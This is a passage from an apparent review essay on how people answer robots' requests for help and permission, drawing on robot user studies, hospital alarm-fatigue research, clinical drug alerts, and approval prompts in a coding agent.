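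Searching again or adding a second searcher doesn't fully solve this. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (2026) reports that when people searched the same displays twice, they missed a target both times in 17.8% of displays of one type. That is far more often than random lapses would explain, and some targets were harder to find than others. Chen and Howe also note that when one searcher misses a rare target, a second searcher tends to miss it too. If neither partner in a couple knows the relevant chemistry, both would approve the descaler.

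Researchers could find out which problem a household has by showing people a scene they had wrongly approved, telling them that it contains a danger and giving them as long as they like to find it. People who then find the cable only needed a reason to look, while those who still see nothing wrong need information, such as a warning about descaler and bleach. A robot can give that warning only if its designers anticipated the danger or its own model of the world includes it. Otherwise, the robot has to rely on cautious habits that work even when nobody recognises the hazard. For example, rinsing the sink with plenty of water before using any new product would have protected this family.

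## User studies with robots that ask for help

In most laboratory experiments so far, people responded to a light, a sound or a picture. When a robot asks for help, they can also refuse, walk past it, feel sorry for it or decide that it shouldn't have needed to ask. Researchers have seen people do all of these things, mostly with robots that were lost, stuck or learning. None of the requests concerned a danger to anyone, so the studies are better evidence of whether people answer and how they feel about being asked than of how carefully they check.

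### Busy people and frequent requests

The largest count of ignored requests comes from a game in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021). In it, 140 people played an IT administrator in a virtual office with 31 rooms. Players walked from room to room servicing computers and lost points if they started a job late. On 20 of their 28 trips, they met a mail robot that was new to the building, which either passed by or asked them to lead it to a room. The robot asked some players for help at one meeting in five and others at every meeting.

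Players ignored 45.3% of the robot's 1,260 requests for help, declined 21.3%, and led it to the right room in 29.3% of cases. The rest were mistakes. How busy players were had by far the largest effect on whether they helped. Busy players helped less when the robot asked often, but frequent asking had no measurable effect on players with free time.

The researchers fitted a formula to these choices. The chance that a person helps is

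1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f)), with f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60br.

Here h is the person's general helpfulness, which the robot can't observe directly. Busyness, b, is the shortest time in which the person could reach the next job, divided by the time available. The last factor, r, is the share of the past five meetings at which the robot asked. It appears only multiplied by b, so it has no effect on someone with unlimited time. For a person of middling helpfulness (h = 0), the formula gives these chances of help:

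| How busy the person is | Robot asks at one meeting in five | Robot asks at every meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Free time (b = 0) | 49% | 49% |
| Fairly busy (b = 1/7) | 24% | 11% |
| Very busy (b = 1/3) | 7% | under 1% |

Helpfulness varies even more between people than between these conditions. In free time, people one standard deviation above average in helpfulness help 92% of the time, compared with 8% for those one standard deviation below. Some players pitied the robot. Others thought it should already know the layout or ask the employees responsible for it.

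The question about the lamp, asked at six in the evening while the phone is ringing, belongs in the bottom row. The same pattern appeared in the chemical plant experiments, where people went back to ignoring unreliable alarms once they had a third task. The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to homes, because they come from about half an hour of play, r covers only five meetings, and in the raw data helping didn't fall steadily as requests became more frequent.

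### A planner that learns whom to ask

Nanavati and colleagues then built the formula into the robot's planner. The robot starts with a broad guess about a person's helpfulness and updates it after each response, though slowly, because people also act on whims. Reaching the right room earns 1 point and each request costs 0.2. Without help, the robot tries one of the 31 rooms at random. If p is the chance of help, and later effects don't count, a request is worthwhile when

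p × (1 − 1/31) > 0.2,

or when p is above about 21%. By this rule the robot should ask a middling person who has free time, but should ask a fairly busy one only if it has asked at no more than one of the last five meetings. The real planner also looks ahead, so it sometimes asks a stranger just to find out how helpful they are.

Another 100 players each met this robot and one of two simpler versions. One version ignored differences between people, and the other ignored how busy people were and how often the robot asked for help. The full planner made 7.8 requests on average, of which 3.9 were unsuccessful. The simpler versions made 9.6 and 10.4, of which 6.4 and 6.9 were unsuccessful. The full planner also received slightly more help than either. One player noticed that the robot "stayed away after telling it no."

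That is an improvement for a robot looking for a room, but it would be a risky way to handle questions about safety. A robot that stops asking unresponsive people still has to act when it is unsure, and a random guess is much worse with a lamp than with a mail delivery. Helping in the game also meant leading the robot to the right door, which takes more attention than saying yes. A planner that counted every answer as help would rate the family member who approves most carelessly as the most helpful, and send that person the most questions. Nanavati and colleagues also raise the concern that a robot that seeks out helpful people could put an unfair share of the work on women.

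### Requests that turn out to be needless

CoBot, a robot at Carnegie Mellon University, carries objects around an office building but has no arms, so someone has to press the lift buttons for it. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about when they would leave their desks to help it. The number of requests in the past week and the time since the last one affected whether people said they would help.

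People in the survey were also less willing to help again soon after a single needless trip. They imagined walking to the lift with the robot and finding someone already there who could have pressed the button. Only 47% said they would then help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if nobody else had been there, though most (83%) said they would still help again eventually. These are predictions about an imagined robot, and people may be more or less patient with a real one.

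People also notice needless questions while they are answering them. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught a humanoid robot named Simon simple concepts, such as a "house" made of a pink triangle above a square. Each person taught Simon under four conditions: it asked nothing, asked after every example, asked only when it judged a question useful, or asked only when the teacher invited questions. Teachers were free to ignore its questions.

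The researchers expected people to answer a larger share of the questions when there were fewer of them, but people answered a smaller share. This was partly because more of the questions were uninformative when Simon asked less often. It could request a change to only one piece at a time, so some questions were just steps towards a useful one. Some teachers tested Simon on the example it had requested and found that it already knew the answer. People did turn down a larger share of the informative questions when Simon asked constantly. So people's willingness to answer seems to depend on both the number of questions and whether they seem worth answering. However, Cakmak and colleagues always paired the same concept with the same way of asking, so some of the difference may come from the concepts.

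Most people preferred the robot Simon when it asked questions, and they thought it more intelligent. Only 6 of the 24 participants taught their concept precisely when Simon asked no questions, and all three kinds of questioning worked better. When Simon asked questions constantly, some teachers felt bombarded, while another found that version "really easy because I didn't have to think." Not thinking does little harm when someone is teaching a robot about paper shapes, but a person who approves a robot's plans without thinking is rubber-stamping them.

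What a robot asks can also affect how accurately people answer. *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* argues that a robot that chooses each question only for what it will learn can slow its teacher down or lead them to make more errors. It proposes choosing questions that follow more easily from one another.

### What one interruption costs

A question can annoy someone without harming their work. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), 30 students walked to one of four work stations while remembering ten words. A hidden operator steered a wheeled robot, which fetched the pen needed at the station and asked one question about where the student was going. Each student did one trial without a question and then 15 with one.

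Students remembered about 75% of the words with or without a question. Only 1 of 27 comparisons with the first trial was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. Yet students rated the robot less helpful whenever it asked, often by less than one point out of five. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked from five metres away, or when it asked "What station are you going to?" instead of a yes-or-no question. Asking at the start or halfway made no significant difference.

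The trial without a question always came first, so some of the drop in ratings may reflect boredom. The robot also brought the right pen whatever the student answered, so every question was unnecessary, and a student who noticed that had good reason to call the robot unhelpful.

Mannem and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask while it is close by, even if the question may prove unnecessary, so that it doesn't have to ask later from farther away. One distance in one short session is limited evidence for this, and a home robot that followed the advice would deliberately ask more than it needs to. The finding about wording also raises a safety problem, since "What is behind the lamp?" would be more annoying than "May I move the lamp?" but harder to rubber-stamp.

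### Helping a robot that keeps getting stuck

In *Help, Anyone?*, Bajones, Weiss and Vincze (2016) tested Hobbit, a robot designed to assist older people, in a laboratory rather than a home. Nineteen pairs of people built Lego models at separate desks while the robot carried bricks and instructions between them. During the middle 20 minutes of a 40-minute task, a hidden operator made every second trip fail. The robot then announced that it was lost, blocked or stuck, and asked someone to push it.

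People met all 112 requests, about six per pair, although one pair did nothing until the experimenter came in and told them to follow the robot's instructions. The person who had given the last command helped in 90% of cases. Ratings of the robot's intelligence dipped during the failures, but the drop was not statistically significant in such a small sample. Helping seemed to make a monotonous task more engaging at first. The researchers noticed that frequent requests soon became annoying, but they did not measure annoyance.

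The Lego builders always helped because they needed the robot in order to finish their own task, while players in the virtual office had nothing to gain and helped less than a third of the time. A household robot is more like the Lego robot, since the person wants the laundry done and the robot isn't doing it while it waits for an answer. That should make people answer more often, but not more carefully, because saying yes is the quickest way to get the robot working again.

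When the robot developed a fault the researchers hadn't planned, the builders also tried what it had asked them to do earlier. This is a sensible first guess with a stuck robot, but someone could likewise give a routine answer to a question about an unlisted hazard.

### When asking makes people trust a robot more

Some people think better of a robot that asks for help. In *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 100 children aged 6 to 10 played a gold-finding game alongside a small robot. Four times, the robot said that its camera had failed or that it didn't know which square to pick. It then asked half of the children for help and told the other half that it would make its own choice. Children trusted the robot more when it asked (2.72, compared with 2.43, on a scale from 0 to 3). Asking made them feel closer to it only if it also said that it was scared or stressed (2.56,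 compared with 2.06 when it said this but didn't ask).

Adults, at least, didn't seem to mind a robot asking for help. In *VADER* (Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas and colleagues, 2024), a robot was sent to clear a table in an office kitchen, with two chairs blocking its way. In one run it asked a volunteer to move them, and in the other it failed without asking. The volunteers' trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the runs. Ahn and colleagues conclude that asking didn't make the robot seem incompetent, but they had complete answers from only 18 people and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

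These results are compatible with the annoyance in other studies, because the studies compared asking with different alternatives. Asking looked good in the children's game, where the robot otherwise guessed blindly, and in the kitchen, where it otherwise failed. It looked worse in the experiment with the pens, where the other robot did the right thing without saying anything. The children also heard only four requests during the game, each with an obvious reason.

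Most questions about rare hazards, like the questions about pens, will look in hindsight like interruptions that achieved nothing. Giving a reason might help, such as "I can't see behind the pitcher," which is close to what the children's robot said about its camera. But Flanagan and colleagues tested a single session and say they can't tell how the effect would develop over time.

Trust also isn't the most important outcome here, because someone who trusts a robot more may be readier to approve what it proposes. Nearly all the children who received requests gave the robot advice about the game at least once. If a household robot asked whoever was nearest, as Ahn's robot does, it might ask the child at the table about the lamp, and the child would probably be glad to answer.

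### Robot errors that people don't catch

One study gives a rough idea of how often people miss a robot's mistakes, although its robot doesn't ask for help. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) had a robot take orders and fetch items in a simulated restaurant. If something went wrong, people could press a button on a tablet, and a language model identified the failure and made a new plan. The robot succeeded in 43 of 50 tasks, compared with 21 of 38 in a trial with other participants and no button.

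The button accounts for only about half of that improvement. Eight tasks succeeded because of it, so without it the robot would have completed 35 of 50, or 70%, compared with 55% in the other trial.

The robot went wrong in 15 of the 50 tasks, and people pressed the button in only eight of those 15, though they were watching closely and errors were common. Sometimes nobody noticed the error, and some people, especially children, tended not to press the button even when the robot failed. Terashima and colleagues expect people to correct a smaller share of errors when they aren't watching all the time. Participants with the button reported less anxiety about the robot than those without it (2.2 out of 5, compared with 3.1), although most who had the button never used it. The comparison is weak because these were different groups, but a safeguard may well reassure a family more than it protects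 them. A robot's questions could have the same effect.

### No record of months at home

None of these studies measured whether a person approved a hazardous action. The table lists what they did measure.

| Study | Each person's contact with the robot | Requests | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanavati and colleagues, first study | 35-minute online study | About 4 to 20 per person | Helping, workload, ratings |
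| Rosenthal and Veloso | 45-minute survey | Imagined | Stated willingness |
| Cakmak and colleagues | Four teaching sessions | Up to one per example | Learning, share of questions answered, ratings |
| Mannem and colleagues | 16 short trials | 15 per person | Words recalled, ratings |
| Bajones and colleagues | 40-minute task | About 6 per pair | Helping, response time, ratings |
| Flanagan and colleagues | About 15 minutes | 4 per child who was asked | Trust, closeness, type of help |
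| Ahn and colleagues | Two attempts at one task | In one attempt | Ratings, task time |
| Terashima and colleagues | Restaurant service | None; people could press a button | Task success, anxiety |

No one in the virtual office received more than twenty requests, a number the invented robot would reach in two days. The studies can therefore show how people react to a burst of requests while the robot is still a novelty, but not how they respond after hundreds of questions.

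*How was your stay?* describes a longer deployment, in which a robot spent three weeks in a kitchen at the headquarters of the robot company Savioke, but it was collecting customer feedback, not asking for permission. Flanagan and colleagues cite longer studies, including one in homes, as evidence that children's interest in robots declines over time. Families that lose interest in a robot may well answer its questions less carefully, but confirming this would require a record of their answers.

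Part of such a record would be easy to collect. Over eight weeks, the robot could log how many questions went unanswered, how quickly people replied, who replied, and whether anyone switched the questions off.

Missed hazards would be far harder to measure. Each household would receive roughly one question about a real hazard in eight weeks, so a study of 100 households would produce about 100 such questions, and someone would have to review the robot's video to identify them. If people refused about half of the hazardous actions, the study could reliably detect a drop in the refusal rate from the first four weeks to the last four only if it was at least about 28 percentage points. To detect a drop half that size, researchers would need about 400 households.

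## Hospital alarms: what is observed at the bedside

Nurses have worked among frequent alarms for decades, and some hospitals have filmed them at work. Unlike the robot studies, these recordings show people who have already heard thousands of alarms and know that missing one can be fatal.

### How a monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen through sensors on the body. It sounds an alarm when a measurement stays outside set limits for a few seconds, or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. It also raises technical alarms, for instance when an electrode comes loose. The hospital chooses default limits, and staff can change many of them for a particular patient.

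A false alarm signals something that isn't happening. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) shows a recording in which a patient, probably while brushing their teeth, set off an alarm for a dangerous heart rhythm. Six of the seven available traces looked alarming, but the seventh, which the bedside screen didn't routinely display, showed a normal heartbeat.

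A valid alarm describes the patient's state correctly, but staff may still have no reason to act on it. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues call an alarm actionable if it is valid and staff treated the patient or consulted a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so, and non-actionable otherwise. In the children's intensive care unit they studied, 95% of heart-rate alarms were valid, meaning the child's heart rate really was outside the set limits, but only 1% were actionable.

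A robot's question can be needless in the same way. The robot may correctly see that a cable is touching a pitcher and ask about it, even though the pitcher is too heavy to fall. A better camera wouldn't have prevented that question.

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm for 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors raised more than 2.5 million alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that warned of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one type of slow heartbeat.

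One patient, whose heartbeat signal was weak in most of the traces, produced 45% of the alarms the researchers checked. Even if all of those alarms were false, about 80% of the rest must have been false too, so this patient alone doesn't account for the high rate of false alarms. Another patient's monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. This patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat that averaged 130–135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Staff could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the alarm for irregular rhythm into a silent message, but they did neither. In a home, one awkwardly placed lamp could likewise cause most of a robot's questions, and moving the lamp would help more than a general limit on how often the robot asks.

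### Filming how quickly nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children in Philadelphia, for 210 hours in total. Half of the sessions were in intensive care and half on a general ward. When an alarm that could signal a life-threatening problem went off and no clinician was in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a door or window. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

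| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses responded more slowly throughout as the number of needless alarms grew. On the ward, the typical response after 80 or more needless alarms was no slower than after a few, but a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for almost an hour. The average response time would not show this pattern, and a robot designer who looked only at typical response times could miss it.

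Alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation for these results. The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. Only 85 of the alarms they timed followed 80 or more needless ones, and these probably came from a few children. The nurses may have learned, correctly, that these children's alarms rarely meant anything. Nearly all the alarms in the study needed no action, so a slow response usually did the child no harm.

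In a larger study, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2017), the same group filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no measurable association with response time. This weakens the earlier result considerably, but leaves open whether years of needless alarms have an effect that two hours of them don't.

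Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* lists the factors that affected response times. Nurses came faster when they had only one patient, when they had responded to that child's alarms before, and when no family member was at the bedside. They slowed down as the shift went on. Nurses with less than a year's experience were faster than their colleagues, perhaps because long exposure dulls responses or because experienced nurses know better which alarms can wait.

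Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Nurses answered those in under a minute on average, versus several minutes for alarms in general, and the hospital concludes that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. That is plausible, but the measure is slightly circular. An alarm counts as actionable partly because a nurse came and did something, which is more likely if the nurse came quickly. Nurses also responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, which the monitor labels as such, whereas a robot's question about an unlisted hazard would have no such label.

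Staff in three Swedish emergency departments also answered urgent alarms quickly. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms in those departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. The researchers estimate that an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the time for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds to the time for low-severity ones. But staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient, just as a person can answer a robot without looking at the lamp.

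### What nurses say and what they do

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, compared nurses' own accounts with photographs from a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit where each baby had a private room. A camera on the monitor captured the doorway every five seconds for almost 2,400 hours, while ten premature babies set off 5,967 critical alarms. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds only 26% of the time.

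In a questionnaire, most of the unit's nurses said critical alarms were clinically relevant, but only 23% said they went straight to the room. Joshi and colleagues think this agrees with the film. But the 23% is a share of nurses, so it isn't comparable with the film's figure, which is a share of alarms.

The nurses said they first look at a handheld device, then check the baby's traces on another screen and consider the baby's history. A nurse who did all this and decided not to go to the baby would look the same on film as one who ignored the alarm. Many alarms also ended before anyone could have arrived. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted 10 seconds or less, while nurses who came within 90 seconds typically took 55 seconds to arrive.

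The number of alarms can't fully explain why nurses don't respond. Two babies each set off between five and six critical alarms an hour. After allowing for the type and length of the alarm, the researchers estimated that one baby had 0.08 times the usual odds of a response and the other 1.7 times. The baby whose alarms nurses rarely answered had a chronic lung disease, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that nurses gave priority to more vulnerable babies. Ten babies are too few to establish this, but the difference fits the idea that nurses judge each patient rather than tire of alarms in general.

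Many of the Dutch nurses said they responded faster when parents were in the room, but the filmed nurses in Philadelphia responded faster when family members were absent. Both could be true, since the hospitals differ. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (Schondelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) gives a possible reason for the Philadelphia result. The researchers followed nine nurses and asked them to explain their decisions aloud. Some said they stayed away because a parent was in the room and would call if something was wrong.

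When those nurses heard an alarm from outside the room, they went to check in 15 of 45 cases. Their other reasons for not going included that the alarm was brief, a colleague was with the patient, or they had just examined the child. These are good reasons, but they may not be the usual ones. *Thinking Aloud*, an editorial on the study, points out that nurses who have to explain themselves may replace a quick habitual judgement with a deliberate one. The observers also noted responses to only about a third of the alarms that the monitors recorded, so the reasons don't cover alarms that the nurse never mentioned. A researcher who asked a family why it approved a robot's plan would have the same difficulty.

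### Surveys and interviews

Surveys can reach more nurses than cameras can, but they provide weaker evidence because the same person reports both the alarms and the fatigue. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (Ali and Alharbi, 2024) surveyed 216 nurses in two Saudi hospitals and measured their fatigue on a scale from 0 to 52. Nurses who estimated that fewer than 30% of their alarms were non-actionable scored 27.6 on average, and those who estimated more than 70% scored 35.4. Non-actionable alarms may have caused the fatigue, but tired and irritated nurses may also remember more alarms as non-actionable.

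About two-thirds of these nurses said they muted or deactivated persistent alarms, and those nurses had higher fatigue scores. The survey's figure combines muting with deactivation, so it may include nurses who muted an alarm while treating the patient, which is normal practice, as well as nurses who switched it off and walked away, which is dangerous.

Interviews give a clearer idea of dangerous responses to alarms. One of the 27 Chinese intensive care nurses interviewed for Zhu, Wei and colleagues' *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) had seen colleagues turn off blood-pressure monitoring, which meant the machine would stay silent even if the pressure fell to 20. Another described a colleague who did not react to an alarm directly in front of him. These accounts show that some nurses disable alarms, but not how many do or how often.

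A nurse manager interviewed for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sometimes gave alarms less attention because they seemed so rarely to end in harm. The same reasoning would apply equally well to a household robot. The manager sounds more like someone weighing a risk than someone who no longer hears the alarm. But one person's experience is a poor guide to how rare the harm is, as it is for the family that has answered 556 questions without meeting a hazard.

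### Deaths after missed alarms

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals and keeps a database of serious incidents, warned in *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) that alarm fatigue was putting patients at serious risk. Between January 2009 and June 2012 it received 98 reports of alarm-related events, of which 80 involved a death and 13 a permanent loss of function, according to ECRI (2013), a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology. A US Food and Drug Administration database contained more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years.

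Some of these patients might have lived if somebody had answered an alarm in time, so the reports are a good reason to take the problem seriously, but they can't show how often it happens. Most hospitals report voluntarily, and The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert, Issue 50* warns readers not to draw conclusions about frequency or trends. The reports also lack a comparison group. Investigators start with a death and look back for an unanswered alarm, without counting patients who recovered after nobody responded or who died despite an immediate response.

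"Alarm-related" also covers much more than alarm fatigue. An absent or inadequate alarm system contributed to 30 events, alarms that staff couldn't hear in all areas contributed to 25, and wrong settings contributed to 21. Cutting alarms could make things worse in hospitals where they are already too few or too quiet.

Surveys can make serious incidents seem more common than they are. In *Nurses’ Clinical Alarm–Related Behaviors and Their Associated Factors*, 62.9% of 434 nurses in Malawi said an alarm-related adverse event had occurred at their institution in the past two years. Many nurses work in the same hospital, so a single widely known event could account for dozens of these answers.

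### Cutting the number of alarms

Hospitals can reduce alarms by widening the limits, waiting longer before the alarm sounds, or improving the signal. Delays work well because many problems pass quickly. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, cite research suggesting that a 15-second delay on low-oxygen alarms removes about half of them, and a 19-second delay about 70%. In a cardiac unit studied by Drew and colleagues, one type of alarm warned of a change in the heart trace that can indicate poor blood supply to the heart only if it lasts at least a minute. Of 6,196 such alarms, 91% lasted less than a minute.

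A delay also holds back real alarms. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that links drops in oxygen lasting more than 60 seconds to death and disability in very premature babies. A 19-second delay would use up almost a third of that minute before a nurse heard the alarm. A household robot can wait more safely, because the danger often begins only when it moves. It can hold still for 20 seconds and look at the lamp from another side before deciding whether to ask.

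Better signals avoid this trade-off. Yousefinya and colleagues describe a project in which staff replaced patients' electrodes every day. Alarms fell by 47% in one unit and 44% in another, while the number of high-priority alarms didn't change. In signal detection terms, the fresh electrodes probably improved the monitor's sensitivity, whereas a delay works more like a higher threshold.

Designers need to know why an alarm ended before they remove it as unnecessary. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 67% of the low-priority oxygen alarms examined stopped without anyone silencing them. The log couldn't show whether the baby had recovered without help or a nurse had given more oxygen. A robot's log could mislead its designers in the same way. If a person moves the pitcher and then says yes to the robot's question, the log contains only the approval,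 and the question looks unnecessary.

Reducing the number of alarms doesn't by itself make anyone safer. It also matters whether staff respond better to the alarms that remain, and there is little evidence that they do. Yousefinya and colleagues trained 60 intensive care nurses in Iran to prepare sensors properly and adjust alarm settings, and observed the unit for 100 hours before the training and 100 hours after.

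| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 694 | 522 |
| False alarms | 552 | 255 |
| Alarms with an effective response | 270 (38.9%) | 245 (46.9%) |
| Alarms with no response from anyone | 298 (42.9%) | 175 (33.5%) |

The share of alarms that received an effective response rose, but the number of effective responses fell slightly because there were fewer alarms. The improvement wasn't statistically significant for any single type of alarm. There was no comparison unit, and true alarms nearly doubled, from 141 to 262. Training nurses shouldn't cause more real emergencies, so the patients may have been sicker in the second period or the observers may have classified alarms differently. If more of the alarms were real, nurses had good reason to respond more often even without the training.

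Yousefinya and colleagues didn't measure harm to patients, which would take a very large study. In the five units that Drew and colleagues observed, 17 of 461 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest in a month, and missed alarms can have contributed to only some of those, if any. This problem would be worse for a robot company. It could show within a week that a new setting had halved the number of questions, but might need years of data from thousands of homes to show that injuries hadn't increased.

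### Drug alerts and reminders

Doctors who use electronic records get a different kind of alert, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a reminder that a patient is due for a vaccination. They can accept the advice or override it, often with one click. These alerts are more like a robot's questions than bedside alarms are, because a doctor can dismiss them without reading them.

In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53% of drug alerts, and that about 53% of those overrides were appropriate. A high override rate is therefore as hard to interpret as a high rate of approving a robot's requests.

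In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians to compare two explanations for why clinicians override alerts. The first was overload, in which case clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complicated patients, or more alerts with no new information. The second was desensitisation, in which case they should accept a new type of alert often at first and less often as the months passed.

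Clinicians in the study were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients and visits made no measurable difference to acceptance, and acceptance of new reminders didn't decline over time.

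This is some of the best evidence against simple habituation, which should have caused a gradual decline. It isn't conclusive, because clinicians who had used the software for years may have been habituated to alerts in general before a new one arrived. Patients who trigger many reminders also tend to have more complicated problems, which leave clinicians less time for each reminder.

The lesson for a robot is to drop a repeated question only if it can tell that nothing relevant has changed since the last answer. Suppose the family said on Monday that a lamp was safe to move, which was true because nothing stood near its cable. If somebody has put a pitcher there by Thursday, the robot can't rely on the remembered answer. Such changes are hardest to rule out when they involve a hazard that nobody has listed.

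### What counts as alarm fatigue

Ancker and colleagues complained that alert fatigue was poorly defined, and the same is true of alarm fatigue. Zhu and colleagues define it as slower and less frequent responses to alarms. Drew and colleagues describe it as desensitisation, a possible cause of slow responses. Yousefinya and colleagues define it as an inability to identify or prioritise alarms, and Ali and Alharbi measure it with a questionnaire.

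Mixing these meanings can make an explanation circular. In 2010, a patient in an American hospital died after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit remembered hearing. Drew and colleagues quote the official investigation, which took the nurses' failure to recall the alarms as a sign of alarm fatigue and concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. But nurses who were busy with another patient, or too far away to hear, wouldn't have remembered the alarms either.

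Zhu and colleagues have since proposed a more specific theory. New nurses lack the knowledge to cope with alarms, so they may stop what they are doing for a trivial one or fail to notice one beside them. With experience and support, most learn to tell alarms apart quickly. Fatigue then sets in only after the demands of a shift exceed what they can manage. Since staffing, sleep and patients change, a nurse can move in and out of this state. The theory would explain why the number of recent alarms alone is a poor predictor of how nurses respond. However, the researchers sorted their interviews into categories taken from the theory, so the interviews couldn't have shown it to be wrong.

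Liu and colleagues look for causes in the person, the workplace and the device, which is useful for designers because each suggests a different remedy. A household could be slow to answer a robot because the parents are exhausted, the kitchen is noisy, or every question sounds the same, and only the last of these is easy for the robot's maker to fix.

### How a home differs from a ward

Nurses meet real problems far more often than a robot's owner would. In the larger Philadelphia study, an actionable alarm occurred about once every 11 hours of filming, while the invented robot in the starting example asks about a real hazard once every 56 days. Seeing real problems regularly reminds nurses why the alarms exist and helps them learn which ones matter. But nurses also face many more alarms. An intensive care bed in San Francisco produced 187 audible alarms a day, while the robot asks only ten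 questions.

Nurses also have training, a professional duty to respond, and rules about switching alarms off. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, require accredited hospitals to have written policies on when staff may disable important alarms and who has the authority to do it. In most homes, any adult could turn off a robot's questions, and the others might not find out.

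Other staff are a further safeguard. On the ward that Schondelmeyer and colleagues observed, alarms sounded both in the room and at a central station, serious ones also lit a lamp above the door, and other staff could pass on the message. Sharing responsibility also has risks. The Dutch nurses found it stressful not to know whether a colleague was already responding, and two parents in different rooms could easily each assume that the other had answered the robot.

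These differences suggest that families would respond less reliably than nurses to a signal that was just as frequent and uninformative, though their lighter load could partly make up for it. The hospital films also recorded only delayed or missing responses, because a nurse has to go to the patient or look at a screen to find out what is wrong. A person at home can immediately say yes to a robot's question without considering it, and a study that timed responses would count that as a success.

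## Software approval prompts in use and under test

A coding agent is an AI program that writes and changes software on someone's computer. Before it runs a command that could do damage, it can show the person the command and wait for them to allow or refuse it. A household robot's request for permission has the same form. One analysis by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so many of them have probably answered far more prompts than anyone in a robot study.

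Programmers also have some advantages over a family with a household robot. They are usually looking at the screen when a prompt appears, they know what many commands do, and they can often undo a mistake.

### What users do with the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The agent can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. People who approved everything by reflex wouldn't reject that many, so at least some users read the plans.

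The gap between 3% and 39% still doesn't measure attention, because a plan contains many things to disagree with, most of them matters of taste, while most single commands are routine. Even a perfectly careful owner of the hypothetical robot would say yes to 99.8% of its questions.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Some of these choices may have been sensible, because a few users run the agent in an isolated environment where it can do little harm.

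People's own accounts are less alarming. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If that is true, a high approval rate matters little, because the prompts people hurry through are mostly routine.

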